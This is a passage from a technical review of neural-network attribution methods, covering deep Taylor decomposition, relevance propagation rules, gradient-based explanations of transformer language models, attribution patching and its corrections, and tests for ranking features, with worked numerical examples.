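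*Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short workshop paper, also begins with a single unit, then restricts the inputs and adds layers. The arithmetic for one unit is easy to check, but the result already depends heavily on the choice of root.

### Biases

Montavon and colleagues require biases to be zero or negative, so that every unit outputs zero when its inputs are all zero. The line from the input to the origin must then contain a root. For example, max(0, 2·x1 − x2 − 1) outputs 4 at (3, 1) and first reaches zero along this line at (0.6, 0.2). The z rule gives relevances of 4.8 and −0.8, which sum to 4. Gradient × input gives 6 and −1, which sum to 5 because it leaves out the bias.

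Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the origin isn't a valid root when the bias is negative, because the unit is inactive there and its gradient is zero. So the unit can't be expanded at the origin. But the z rule uses the origin only as the end of the line it searches for a root, and the root it uses lies at the edge of the active region.

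Trained networks usually have positive biases too. Montavon and colleagues treat each positive bias as an extra unit that can receive relevance. If the bias in the example is +1, the unit outputs 6, and the z⁺ rule gives 5.14 to x1 and 0.86 to the bias. Conservation still holds, but the features' relevances add up to less than the score.

### Any split with the right sum

The six rules are special cases of one formula in the supplement to Montavon and colleagues' paper. To find a root, one moves from the input along a direction v until the unit switches off. If the unit has weights w and relevance R, feature i then receives

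Rᵢ = R · vᵢ·wᵢ / Σₖ vₖ·wₖ

The shares add up to R as long as the sum in the denominator isn't zero. Setting vᵢ = rᵢ/wᵢ produces any chosen relevances rᵢ that sum to R, except that a feature with a weight of zero always receives zero relevance.

In the example, the root (3 − r/2, 6 − r) gives x1 a relevance of r and x2 a relevance of 5 − r. The root (1.75, 3.5) splits the relevance equally, (3, 6) assigns all of it to x2, and (−47, −94) gives x1 a relevance of 100 and x2 a relevance of −95.

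Restricting the features to possible values rules out some splits. If both features must lie between 0 and 3, the relevance of x1 must be between 3 and 6, and that of x2 between −1 and 2, so x2's relevance could still be positive or negative.

The z⁺ rule does not use the nearest root, though doing so would settle which root to choose. Its root (0.5, 1) is 2.5 away from the input, while (1, 2) is only 2.24 away and also has no negative features. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge in a table that their z rules don't use the nearest root. They search along a line because finding the nearest root within a restricted set of inputs can be difficult. That is a good reason to use a quick rule, but it doesn't make the rule's split more correct than another.

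### Deep networks without extra training

In a deep network, a hidden unit's relevance depends on the layers above it as well as on its own output. Expanding this relevance requires knowing how it changes with the outputs of the layer below.

Montavon and colleagues offer two solutions. The first trains a small extra model to predict a unit's relevance from the outputs below it, with a negative bias that depends on the relevances above. Because the predictions contain errors, relevance is only approximately conserved. The second needs no training and assumes that a unit's relevance equals its output times a positive constant. If a unit outputs 5 and has a relevance of 10, the constant is 2. Multiplying a function by 2 does not move its roots and doubles all its first-order terms, so the features' shares stay the same. This holds for any positive constant, so the rules for a single unit apply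 unchanged to any layer.

This factor isn't really constant. If the layer above uses the z⁺ rule, the relevance of unit k is

R_k = a_k · Σₗ (w⁺ₖₗ · Rₗ / Σⱼ aⱼ · w⁺ⱼₗ)

where a_k is the unit's output, Rₗ is the relevance of a unit in the layer above and w⁺ₖₗ is the connecting weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. The sum after a_k is the factor. Montavon and colleagues say that it depends mainly on relevance in the higher layers and only weakly on the activity below.

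A network with two hidden units shows how this can fail:

f = max(0, a1 − a2), where a1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2) and a2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

At (3, 1) the hidden units output 5 and 4, so the score is 1. Only the first hidden unit has a positive weight in the top unit, so the z⁺ rule gives it all the relevance, and its factor is 1/5 = 0.2. Under the assumption, its relevance is 0.2·(2·x1 − x2). Its true relevance near this input is the whole score, x1 − 2·x2. The two formulas agree at (3, 1), but at (2.5, 1) the assumed relevance is 0.8 and the true relevance is 0.5.

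Using the w² rule on the lowest layer, as Montavon and colleagues allow, gives x1 a relevance of 0.8 and x2 0.2. Applying the same nearest-root method to the true relevance gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The assumption reverses the ranking, even though both results add up to the score.

If every layer uses the z rule and there are no biases, the factor is exactly constant within a linear region and equals the derivative of the score with respect to the unit's output. The final relevances are then the same as gradient × input, which gives 3 and −2 in the example. Under these conditions, the z rule satisfies the assumption exactly, but it reproduces the gradient-based result that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on.

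### Two digits side by side

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on the small network whose squared derivatives and nearest-root decompositions had given incomplete maps. Each image was 28 by 56 pixels, and the network had to output 100 if a digit from 0 to 3 stood next to the distracting digit, and 0 if not. They used these targets instead of a probability so that all positive images would have about the same amount of relevance to distribute. The network summed the outputs of a single layer of 400 hidden ReLU units, and its biases could not be positive.

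All four explanations placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. They differed in how much of the digit they covered and in whether the relevances added up to the output.

| Explanation | Coverage | Sum of the relevances |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | Strong on some points of the digit and weak on others, with much relevance at the border | Doesn't measure the output |
| Taylor decomposition from a near root | A few selected parts of the digit | Well below the output |
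| Layer by layer, w² rule | Similar parts, but blurred and slightly out of line with the digit | Equal to the output |
| Layer by layer, zᴮ rule | The whole digit, blurred but in the right place | Equal to the output |

Under the w² rule, a hidden unit divides its relevance according to its weights and not the pixels' values, so the division is the same for every image that activates the unit. This probably explains why the relevance did not align with the digit. Under the zᴮ rule, a white pixel receives relevance only through positive weights and a black pixel only through negative ones.

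The sums are weaker evidence than they seem, because these rules conserve relevance by construction. Montavon and colleagues point out that giving every pixel an equal share of the output, or giving the first pixel all of it, would also produce non-negative relevances with the correct sum. The better evidence is that the relevance fell on the digit, but they show this in example heatmaps and don't measure how much of it fell there.

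In a network with two such layers, the squared gradient and the Taylor decomposition of the whole network gave noisier maps than in the smaller network, while the layer-wise maps stayed much the same. The trained relevance model and the training-free assumption gave maps of similar quality.

For photographs, Montavon and colleagues used the training-free method on two ImageNet classifiers, CaffeNet and GoogleNet, with the zᴮ rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule above it. In their eight examples, the maps covered whole objects, including both frogs in a picture of two, while the gradient concentrated on a few pixels. The method assigned some relevance to the background when sheep overlapped or a scooter stood in a busy street. They attribute this to confusion in the network as well as in the method, but one can't tell the two apart from a heatmap alone.

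The supplement compares these maps with maps from older rules for layer-wise relevance propagation. The αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well for CaffeNet, but its maps were too sparse for GoogleNet and had a lot of negative relevance for the digits. Deep Taylor maps varied less between networks, but the older rules gave sharper maps and assigned less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this difference to future work.

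### Do the roots satisfy Taylor's theorem?

Sixt and Landgraf examine the derivation instead of the heatmaps. In a ReLU network, a first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only if the root point lies in the input's linear region. They prove that expanding layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root may lie, because each unit's relevance depends on the network above it. Valid roots may therefore still be too close to the input to be informative, which was one reason for abandoning the whole-network expansion.

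In the two-unit network above, for example, the z⁺ root for the first hidden unit is (0.5, 1). This is a proper root for that unit alone, but the top unit switches off at x1 = 2 on the way there, so the gradient of the score is (1, −2) at the input and (0, 0) at the root. The relevances still add up to 1, since the rule divides whatever relevance it receives, but they are not first-order terms of the relevance in the actual network.

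Their next result concerns root points that stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly. If all the roots are fixed in this way and lie in the permitted region, the exact layer-by-layer expansion reduces to

R(x) = R(x̃) + ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x̃)

where ⊙ means multiplying feature by feature. With x̃ at the origin and R(0) = 0, this is gradient × input. Sixt and Landgraf argue that fixing one root for each linear region would be a sensible choice, since it would save repeated searches. It would also bring back the unstable gradient that the method was designed to avoid.

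Roots that move with the input lead to the opposite problem. In the unit max(0, 2·x1 − x2), a root fixed at the origin gives x1 a relevance of 2·x1, whose derivatives with respect to x1 and x2 are 2 and 0. The nearest root moves with the input and gives x1 a relevance of 0.8·(2·x1 − x2), whose derivatives are 1.6 and −0.8. If x1 and x2 are outputs of a lower layer, the next expansion uses these derivatives, so the way a root moves affects every layer below it.

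The theory doesn't restrict this movement. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that someone could justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots, and that such a theory is insufficient. In practice, people choose from a short list of published rules rather than designing roots to produce a particular heatmap. But the Taylor derivation can't support one rule over another if it would support every alternative equally well. Sixt and Landgraf also contrast Shapley values, which are the only values that satisfy a certain set of four requirements, with deep Taylor decomposition, which has no comparable result.

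Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus would remove the linear regions. But each expansion differentiates the relevance from the layer above, which already contains derivatives, so a network with n layers would involve derivatives of order n. Nobody knows how these long chains of derivatives behave.

### The test on 1,000 inputs

Sixt and Landgraf also checked the roots numerically. Their network had ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten units each, with random weights and no positive biases. They drew 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1 and calculated the root points for the z, w² and z⁺ rules and for the γ rule with γ = 1. If a root lies in the input's linear region, the gradient must be the same at the root and the input.

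None of the four rules met this condition for all its roots. Some root points had exactly the same network output as the input, so they can't explain why the output is as high as it is. The test is somewhat lenient, because two separate regions may have the same gradient and Sixt and Landgraf did not check whether a path with constant gradient connected the points.

In another respect the test may be too strict. The formula for a root point uses the unit's output to decide how far to move from the input, but the published pseudocode uses the unit's relevance. For the unit that outputs 5 at (3, 1), the nearest root is (1, 2). If its relevance is 10, the pseudocode moves twice as far, to (−1, 3), well inside the unit's inactive region. Both versions give the same relevances, so the close agreement with an existing software package doesn't rule out this error. If the experiment followed the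 pseudocode, some of the roots it rejected were not the ones defined by the theory.

Because the network was small and untrained, the test also can't measure how often roots leave the region in networks that people use. Sixt and Landgraf needed only one counterexample to disprove a general claim. They expect larger networks to do worse because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. The two-unit network is a counterexample that doesn't depend on their code.

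### Mixed rules and steadier maps

The z⁺ rule has another weakness when every layer uses it. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that maps from many propagation methods, though not DeepLIFT, do not depend on the parameters of the later layers. This happens with the z⁺ rule because it multiplies relevances by matrices without negative entries, and a product of such matrices quickly approaches a single pattern.

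For example, suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. One explanation starts with all the relevance on the first unit and another with all of it on the second. After one layer, the first unit below holds 70% in one case and 40% in the other. After three layers, the figures are 58% and 56%. Explanations of "cat" and "dog" can therefore produce almost the same map.

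Defenders of layer-wise relevance propagation answer that one shouldn't use the same rule in every layer. In a 2019 overview, Montavon and other developers of the method recommended combining the z rule, the γ rule and the ε rule, which adds a small number ε to the denominator of the z rule. Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed a similar mixture in 2020, with the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and the z rule in the fully connected layers above them. The resulting maps changed when a different class was explained.

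Sixt and Landgraf consider this an improvement, but an incomplete one. The z⁺ rule still produces a fixed pattern within the convolutional layers, and the layers above can only make parts of it stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 positions, the class affects the map only at that resolution. This may be enough to find an animal in a photograph, but not to show which facial details distinguished it from another species.

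The other argument for propagation is that it reduces noise. Suppose a unit receives contributions of 6 and −5.9, so its output is 0.1, and its relevance is 1. The z rule divides by 0.1 and gives the inputs relevances of 60 and −59. Such large opposing values can make a heatmap unreadable. The ε rule with ε = 0.5 divides by 0.6 instead and gives 10 and about −9.83, but these add up to only 0.17, so relevance is not conserved. The z⁺ rule gives 1 and 0, which is even less noisy but hides the negative contribution.

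Reducing noise can also make explanations more stable from one input to the next. In the auction where the selling price is the higher of two bids, gradient × input assigns the entire price to the higher bidder. If the bids are 1,100 and 1,099, the first bidder receives 1,100 and the second nothing. Raising the second bid to 1,101 reverses this, although the price has risen by only 1. A network can calculate the price as

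½ · [max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1) + max(0, x1 + x2)]

For this network, the z⁺ rule gives the bidders 550.5 and 549.5 before the change, and 550 and 551 afterwards. For the original bids of 1,100 and 900, it gives 650 and 450, the same as the Shapley values.

As with DeepLIFT, the result depends on how the network calculates its output. Another network could compute the same price as max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2). For bids of 1,100 and 900, the z⁺ rule then gives 200 to the higher bidder and 900 to the lower. The explanation is still stable and complete, but it reverses the ranking of the bidders, so stability can't show that a rule is right about the features.

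Supporters can also point to practical results, such as the close agreement between z⁺ maps and the relevant objects on CLEVR-XAI, a benchmark of questions about computer-generated scenes. Such results can justify using a rule for a particular kind of network and task, whether or not the Taylor derivation holds. The 2019 overview advises users to examine the network's layers and to ask people which explanation they understand best. This can help produce useful heatmaps, but the explanation people understand best may not match what the network computed.

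*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) treats the choice of root as an optimisation problem, starting from findings that roots could extend beyond the locally linear region. Optimisation still needs a criterion for comparing roots, and total relevance can't provide one because every root at the edge of a unit's active region gives the same total.

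## Using both on language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, an embedding has 3,072 numbers. Neither method can use the token as a feature, because no other token lies a small step away from "cat". So both methods differentiate the score with respect to the embedding. This gives 3,072 derivatives per token, which a user has to reduce to one number.

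### One number per token

In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) reduce each token's plain gradient to one number by adding up either the absolute values or the squares of its entries. For gradient × input, they multiply each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding and add up the results (the dot product). These choices can rank tokens differently, even when there are only two tokens and each embedding has only two numbers.

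| Token | Embedding | Derivatives | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (3, 6) | 9 | 45 | 0 |
| B | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A scores highest on the first two measures, but they discard the sign. The dot product keeps the sign, but its positive and negative terms can cancel, as they do for A.

The dot product estimates how much the score would fall if the token's embedding were all zeros. No word has a zero embedding, and training does little to make the model's output sensible there, whereas an all-black photograph is at least a possible photograph. Another word makes a better reference. If the replacement for A has the embedding (1, −1), subtracting it from A's embedding gives (1, 0), and A's first-order term is 3 instead of 0. Sarpong and Commey also list a paraphrase of the whole sentence as a possible reference, but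 subtracting its embeddings one by one works only if the two sentences have the same number of tokens in matching positions.

### How normalisation and attention break completeness

Gradient × input is complete in ReLU networks without biases because doubling the input doubles the score. Many language models also have no biases in their linear layers, but they are transformers, which contain layer normalisation and attention, and these operations don't scale in this way (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022, *XAI for Transformers*).

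Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Doubling it to (6, 2) doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the result is still (1, −1). Every pair whose first number is larger becomes (1, −1). If the score is five times the first output, it is 5 for all these pairs, so both derivatives are zero and gradient × input assigns 0 to both numbers.

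With more than two numbers, the derivatives are usually not all zero, but gradient × input still adds up to zero, because doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged. Programs add a small constant ε to the variance before taking the square root. Ali and colleagues show that the share of the relevance that gets through is then ε/(ε + variance), or about 0.001% for a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001. Many transformers also have connections that bypass the normalisation, so the total at the input embeddings need not be zero, but it no longer has a fixed relation to the score.

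Attention lets the model combine information from several tokens. At each position, the model computes a query and compares it with the key of every token it can attend to. Softmax turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' values.

Suppose two tokens are the numbers x1 = 2 and x2 = 0, which serve as both keys and values, and the query is 1. The match scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 · 2 = 1.76. Raising x1 increases both the value and the weight on it, so the derivative of the output with respect to x1 is 1.09 rather than 0.88, and gradient × input gives x1 a relevance of 2.18. The query gets another 0.42 for its effect on the weights, so the total is 2.60, which exceeds the output by 0.84. In Ali and colleagues' formula, this excess is twice the covariance between the match scores and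 the tokens, or 2 · 0.42.

### Treating the factors as constants

Ali and colleagues restore completeness by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants when computing derivatives. The forward calculation still uses their actual values, so the prediction doesn't change. In code, this means adding one instruction to each attention and normalisation layer, then computing gradient × input as usual.

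In the normalisation example, the score becomes 5 · (x1 − x2)/2 when the standard deviation is fixed at 1. Its derivatives are 2.5 and −2.5, so the relevances are 7.5 and −2.5, which add up to 5. In the attention example, x1 gets a relevance of 0.88 · 2 = 1.76 and the query gets 0. Both results are complete, because the relevances in each example add up to the score.

Unlike the gradient, the frozen derivative doesn't measure how the score responds to a small change in the input. In the normalisation example, raising x1 from 3 to 3.1 doesn't change the score, although the frozen derivative is 2.5.

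Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the relevances with the score in two trained transformers. They found that freezing brought the sums much closer to the scores, and they attribute the small remaining gaps to biases. In the model that classified handwritten digits, the sums from ordinary gradient × input were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

They also started with every word replaced by a placeholder, restored the words in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On the film-review sentences of SST-2, ordinary gradient × input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalisation to 0.907, and freezing both to 0.908, so most of the improvement came from freezing the normalisation. Freezing both gave the best result on all nine datasets, but freezing attention alone made the result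 slightly worse on two.

Freezing the attention weights leaves out why the model attended to a token. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits the relevance of each product of attention weight and value equally between the two. The weight's half is passed back through the softmax by gradient × input, then split equally between the query and key. Normalisation factors stay frozen. For the attention example, this gives the following relevances.

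| Method | x1 | x2 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.18 | 0 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| Attention weights frozen | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.99 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.09 |

AttnLRP's relevances don't add up to the output of 1.76, because the softmax passes on only 0.21 of the 0.88 relevance it receives. Arras and colleagues defend this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, since the softmax's weights are nonzero even when all the match scores are zero. The comparison is reasonable, but it means AttnLRP is only approximately a decomposition.

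*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes equal splitting because its results depend on the order of multiplication. For x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), the output is 24. Multiplying x1 and x2 first gives relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying x2 and x3 first gives 12, 6 and 6. The paper also tested two small attention networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's relevances for the two had a correlation of only 0.79.

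### Which version finds the right words

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model must choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The score to be explained is the difference between the two forms' logits, and the explanation should identify the verb's subject. Their comparison includes ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit among the model's blocks and traces the attention blocks' shares back to the input tokens, but not those of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). The table gives the fraction of correctly predicted sentences in which part of the subject was among the two tokens with the highest relevance.

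| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| Propagation, attention weights frozen | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
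| Random relevances | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

Ordinary gradient × input is barely better than chance on GPT-2 XL and slightly worse on GPT-2 small, where freezing raises the result from 0.262 to 0.738. The plain gradient does well on BERT but is close to chance on Llama. No method is best in every case, and Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking differs between such similar models.

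The benchmark assumes that the model used the subject. This is plausible, but in "these keys are" a model could also take the plural from "these". A study by You and colleagues instead compared attributions with the change in the logit when one word is masked. For BERT on SST, attributions computed with frozen attention weights correlated at 0.52 with this change, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer film reviews from IMDB, the figures were 0.26 and 0.25. So in BERT, AttnLRP finds the subject more often, while freezing agrees at least as well with the effect of masking words. Masking can understate a word's importance, because the logit changes little if another word in the sentence carries the same information.

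### The detached Jacobian

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) extends freezing to the activation functions and explains the model's whole output vector instead of one logit. Modern activation functions are often products, such as Swish, which is x·sigmoid(x), so one can freeze the sigmoid and leave x as the variable. At x = 2 the frozen slope is 0.88 and the output is 0.88 · 2 = 1.76, the same arithmetic as in the attention example.

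When the normalisation factors, attention weights and activation factors are frozen, the derivatives of all the outputs form one matrix per input token. Golden calls this set of matrices the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results should reproduce the output vector. In tests on Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the error's standard deviation was about a millionth of the output's with 32-bit numbers and about a thousandth with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary derivatives did not reproduce the output.

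Golden then found the strongest directions in each token's matrix and looked up the words nearest to them. A few directions dominated each matrix. Llama 3.2 3B continues the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". For this prompt, the strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most" and "one", and some input directions corresponded to "bridge" and "Marin". Other input directions had no clear connection to the prompt.

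We can tell from the tiny error that the program froze everything it had to, but not that it assigned credit correctly. Suppose part of a network multiplies a gate of 3, which comes from one token, by a value of 4, which comes from another. Freezing the gate gives all 12 to the second token, and freezing the value gives all 12 to the first, yet both reconstruct the output exactly. Golden freezes the gate in Llama's activation function, while AttnLRP splits the credit equally, which here would give each token 6. Both choices are conventions.

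The matrices also hold only for the exact input at which Golden computed them, and they can be very different a short distance away. He considers this less of a problem for language models because their inputs are always whole tokens. But because the inputs can change only by whole tokens, the detached Jacobian can't predict the effect of replacing a word.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

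Researchers often want to know which components of a language model, such as attention heads or single units, caused a prediction. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a name. They run it again on one prompt, replacing a component's activation with its activation on the other prompt, and record how the score changes. This is accurate but slow, because every component needs its own run and GPT-2 small alone has 144 attention heads.

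Attribution patching replaces these runs with a first-order Taylor expansion. If a component's activation is a in one run and a′ in the other, the estimate is

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ ∇f(a) · (a′ − a)

where f is the score as a function of that activation. One run on each prompt and one backward pass give estimates for all components. The second prompt supplies a natural reference point here, so nobody has to invent a blank input or search for a root.

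In the running example, f = x1² + 2·x2 − 1, suppose x1 and x2 are two units inside a network that output (1, 0) on the reference prompt and (3, 1) on the prompt of interest. Activation patching gives the true effects, 8 for x1 and 2 for x2. For x1, attribution patching gives 4 if it uses the derivative from the reference prompt, which matches the Taylor decomposition from (1, 0), and 12 if it uses the derivative from the prompt of interest. The derivative halfway between the two gives the correct 8.

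The halfway derivative is exact here because the score contains no power above a square. *Whose Effect Is It?*, a 2026 paper on learned interventions, supports its use more generally by showing that, on mirrored sets of prompts, the usual estimate has about twice the error of the halfway estimate, with the opposite sign. For example, if the score is x³ and the activation x changes from 0 to 1, the true effect is 1, the average of the estimates from the two ends is 1.5, and the halfway estimate is 0.75.

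### When the estimate fails

Attribution patching fails badly when attention is saturated. Suppose a head compares two tokens, and the first has a match score 8 higher than the second, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. Swapping the query reverses the gap, and the weight falls to 0.0003. The initial slope of the weight with respect to the gap is only about 0.0003, so multiplying it by the gap's change of −16 gives an estimate of −0.005. The true change is almost −1. A researcher who used attribution patching to choose components for closer study would have missed this head.

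The estimate can also fail when effects cancel. A component may influence the score through two routes, as in f = 3·a − 3·min(a, 1). At a = 0 the slopes of 3 and −3 cancel, so the estimate is zero for any swap. But if a swap raises a to 2, the score rises by 3, because the second route's contribution stops changing at a = 1.

Measurements in real models vary widely. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the two methods on the connections between components and finds a fairly weak match (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit has a slope of 0.531, which the paper interprets as attribution patching overestimating effects by a factor of two, but these results don't show a general overestimate. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope is the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The correlation is about 0.52, close to the slope, so the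 two sets of scores have nearly the same spread and the shallow slope mostly reflects scatter. Attribution patching does overestimate the effect of one connection that the paper examines closely, because that effect levels off as the activation moves toward its value on the other prompt.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies both methods to models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. For one model, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089 and not statistically significant. When the researchers changed a direction in the instruction, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any of their other changes, but activation patching measured a negative effect.

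### Repairs and their gains

*AtP* (2024) fixes the problem of saturated attention by calculating the softmax exactly. When a query or key changes, its method, AtP\*, recalculates the attention weights and applies the linear estimate only to the rest of the network. In the example above, it uses the true change in the weight, almost −1, instead of −0.005. The extra computation is about as much as the attention calculation in an ordinary run.

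*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network after the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

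Zhang and Wang instead add the second-order Taylor term for the whole network:

½ · (a′ − a)ᵀ H (a′ − a)

where H contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. A program can calculate this term with one additional backward pass, without constructing all of H. For x1 in the running example, it adds 4 to the reference-prompt estimate of 4, which gives the true 8. The term would add nothing in a ReLU network, but most language models use smooth activation functions.

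If the two activations are far apart, one can divide the distance into several steps and apply the correction at each. Integrated Gradients also uses steps, but with first derivatives only. Zhang and Wang tested these options on attention heads and other components, comparing the five components with the largest true effects. In the name task, the model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The errors are percentages of the range of true effects.

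| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order term | Second-order term, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

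Five steps removed more than 80% of the error in the name task on GPT-2 and Llama, but on Pythia a single correction more than doubled the error because the activations were too far apart.

Because Integrated Gradients is complete, its estimate must approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Yet on Pythia's name task, even 35 steps left an error of about 18.5%. Too few steps can't easily explain this, so the calculation may have estimated a slightly different swap from the one that activation patching carried out. Zhang and Wang consider Integrated Gradients to require too much compute for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, at about 25 GPU-days per task. But by their count, its ten steps take as many backward passes as the five-step correction, which they did run.

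Their warning score may be more useful than the correction. It is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, so it needs no activation patching. For x1 it is 4/4 = 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off. On GPT-2, correcting only flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. One GPT-2 attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The score flagged it, and the correction moved it to 12th.

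*RelP* (2025) replaces the derivative with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation and multiplies that coefficient by the difference in activations. Zhang and Wang credit RelP with more faithful circuit discovery but leave it out of their comparison because it works with different components.

In the attention example, freezing the coefficient helps when x1 is swapped from 2 to 0, which lowers the output by 1.76. The ordinary derivative gives an estimate of 2.18, while the frozen coefficient of 0.88 gives exactly 1.76. But swapping x1 from 2 to 1 lowers the output by 1.03, and the derivative's estimate of 1.09 is closer than the coefficient's 0.88. So completeness relative to zero doesn't guarantee a good estimate for another prompt.

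### Attribution graphs

Zhang and Wang list Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing among the methods that build on attribution. The attribution graphs in this work show how parts of a model contribute to one another and to a prediction on a single prompt. The researchers replaced the MLPs with a trained substitute made of units called features, few of which are active at once and many of which have a recognisable meaning. They then froze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that prompt.

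Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is then linear. If a feature has an activation of 3, reaches a later position with an attention weight of 0.8, and connects to the next feature with a weight of 0.5, it contributes 3 · 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.2 to that feature's input. Adding up all these contributions and the biases gives the input exactly, with no Taylor remainder. The substitute doesn't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, so the graph includes error nodes for the difference. These nodes make the totals exact, but nobody knows what they represent.

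The graph also leaves the frozen attention weight unexplained. If another word in the prompt raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.8, that word accounts for 1.05 of the 1.2 contribution, but the graph assigns all 1.2 to the first feature. How much this matters depends on the prediction. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, freezing the attention weights preserved 0.90 of the effect of swapping a model's whole internal state at one point, but the side effects of learned interventions ran largely through the attention weights.

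The contributions are also exact only for a feature's input. Suppose the next feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1, and its input is 1.5. Removing the contribution of 1.2 leaves 0.3, or 20% of the input, and the feature switches off completely. Predicting that change requires running the model again without the first feature.

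## Testing whether the right features are ranked first

Different methods did best on the two BERT tests, finding a verb's subject and matching the effect of masking a word. Such disagreements are common because each kind of test is based on a different assumption about what a correct explanation looks like.

| Test | What researchers do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove the highest-ranked features first and measure how far the score falls | The model treats the damaged input much as it treated the intact one |
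| Deletion with retraining | Remove the top features from the training data, train a new model and measure its accuracy | The new model relies on the same features as the old one |
| Object location | Check whether the relevance falls on the object that the model named | The model used the object and not its surroundings |
| Known answer | Train a model on an artificial task with known relevant features | The model solves the task in the intended way |
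| Randomisation | Replace trained weights with random ones and compare the explanations | A different network should get a different explanation |

### The reference inside a deletion test

A deletion test can favour explanations whose reference resembles the value that replaces deleted features, as Picard and colleagues proved for linear models. For example, the linear score 3·x1 + x2 equals 9 at the input (1, 6), and which feature is more important depends on how we remove them.

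| Replacement | Fall for x1 | Fall for x2 | Explanation with the same values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 6 | Gradient × input |
| Training mean, here (0, 5) | 3 | 1 | Taylor decomposition from the mean |
| The feature's own value minus 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Gradient, times 0.1 |

In any smooth model, a test with tiny perturbations will favour the gradient, whatever the model has learned.

Which method does better in a deletion test can also depend on how many features are deleted. The score min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.3·x3 is 1.3 at (1, 1, 1), where the gradient is (0, 0, 0.3). Integrated Gradients from the origin gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. Setting x3 to zero, the first deletion under the gradient ranking, lowers the score to 1, while setting x1 to zero, a first deletion under Integrated Gradients, leaves it at 1.3. After two deletions, Integrated Gradients does better, because removing x1 and x2 lowers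 the score to 0.3, while removing x3 and x1 lowers it only to 1.

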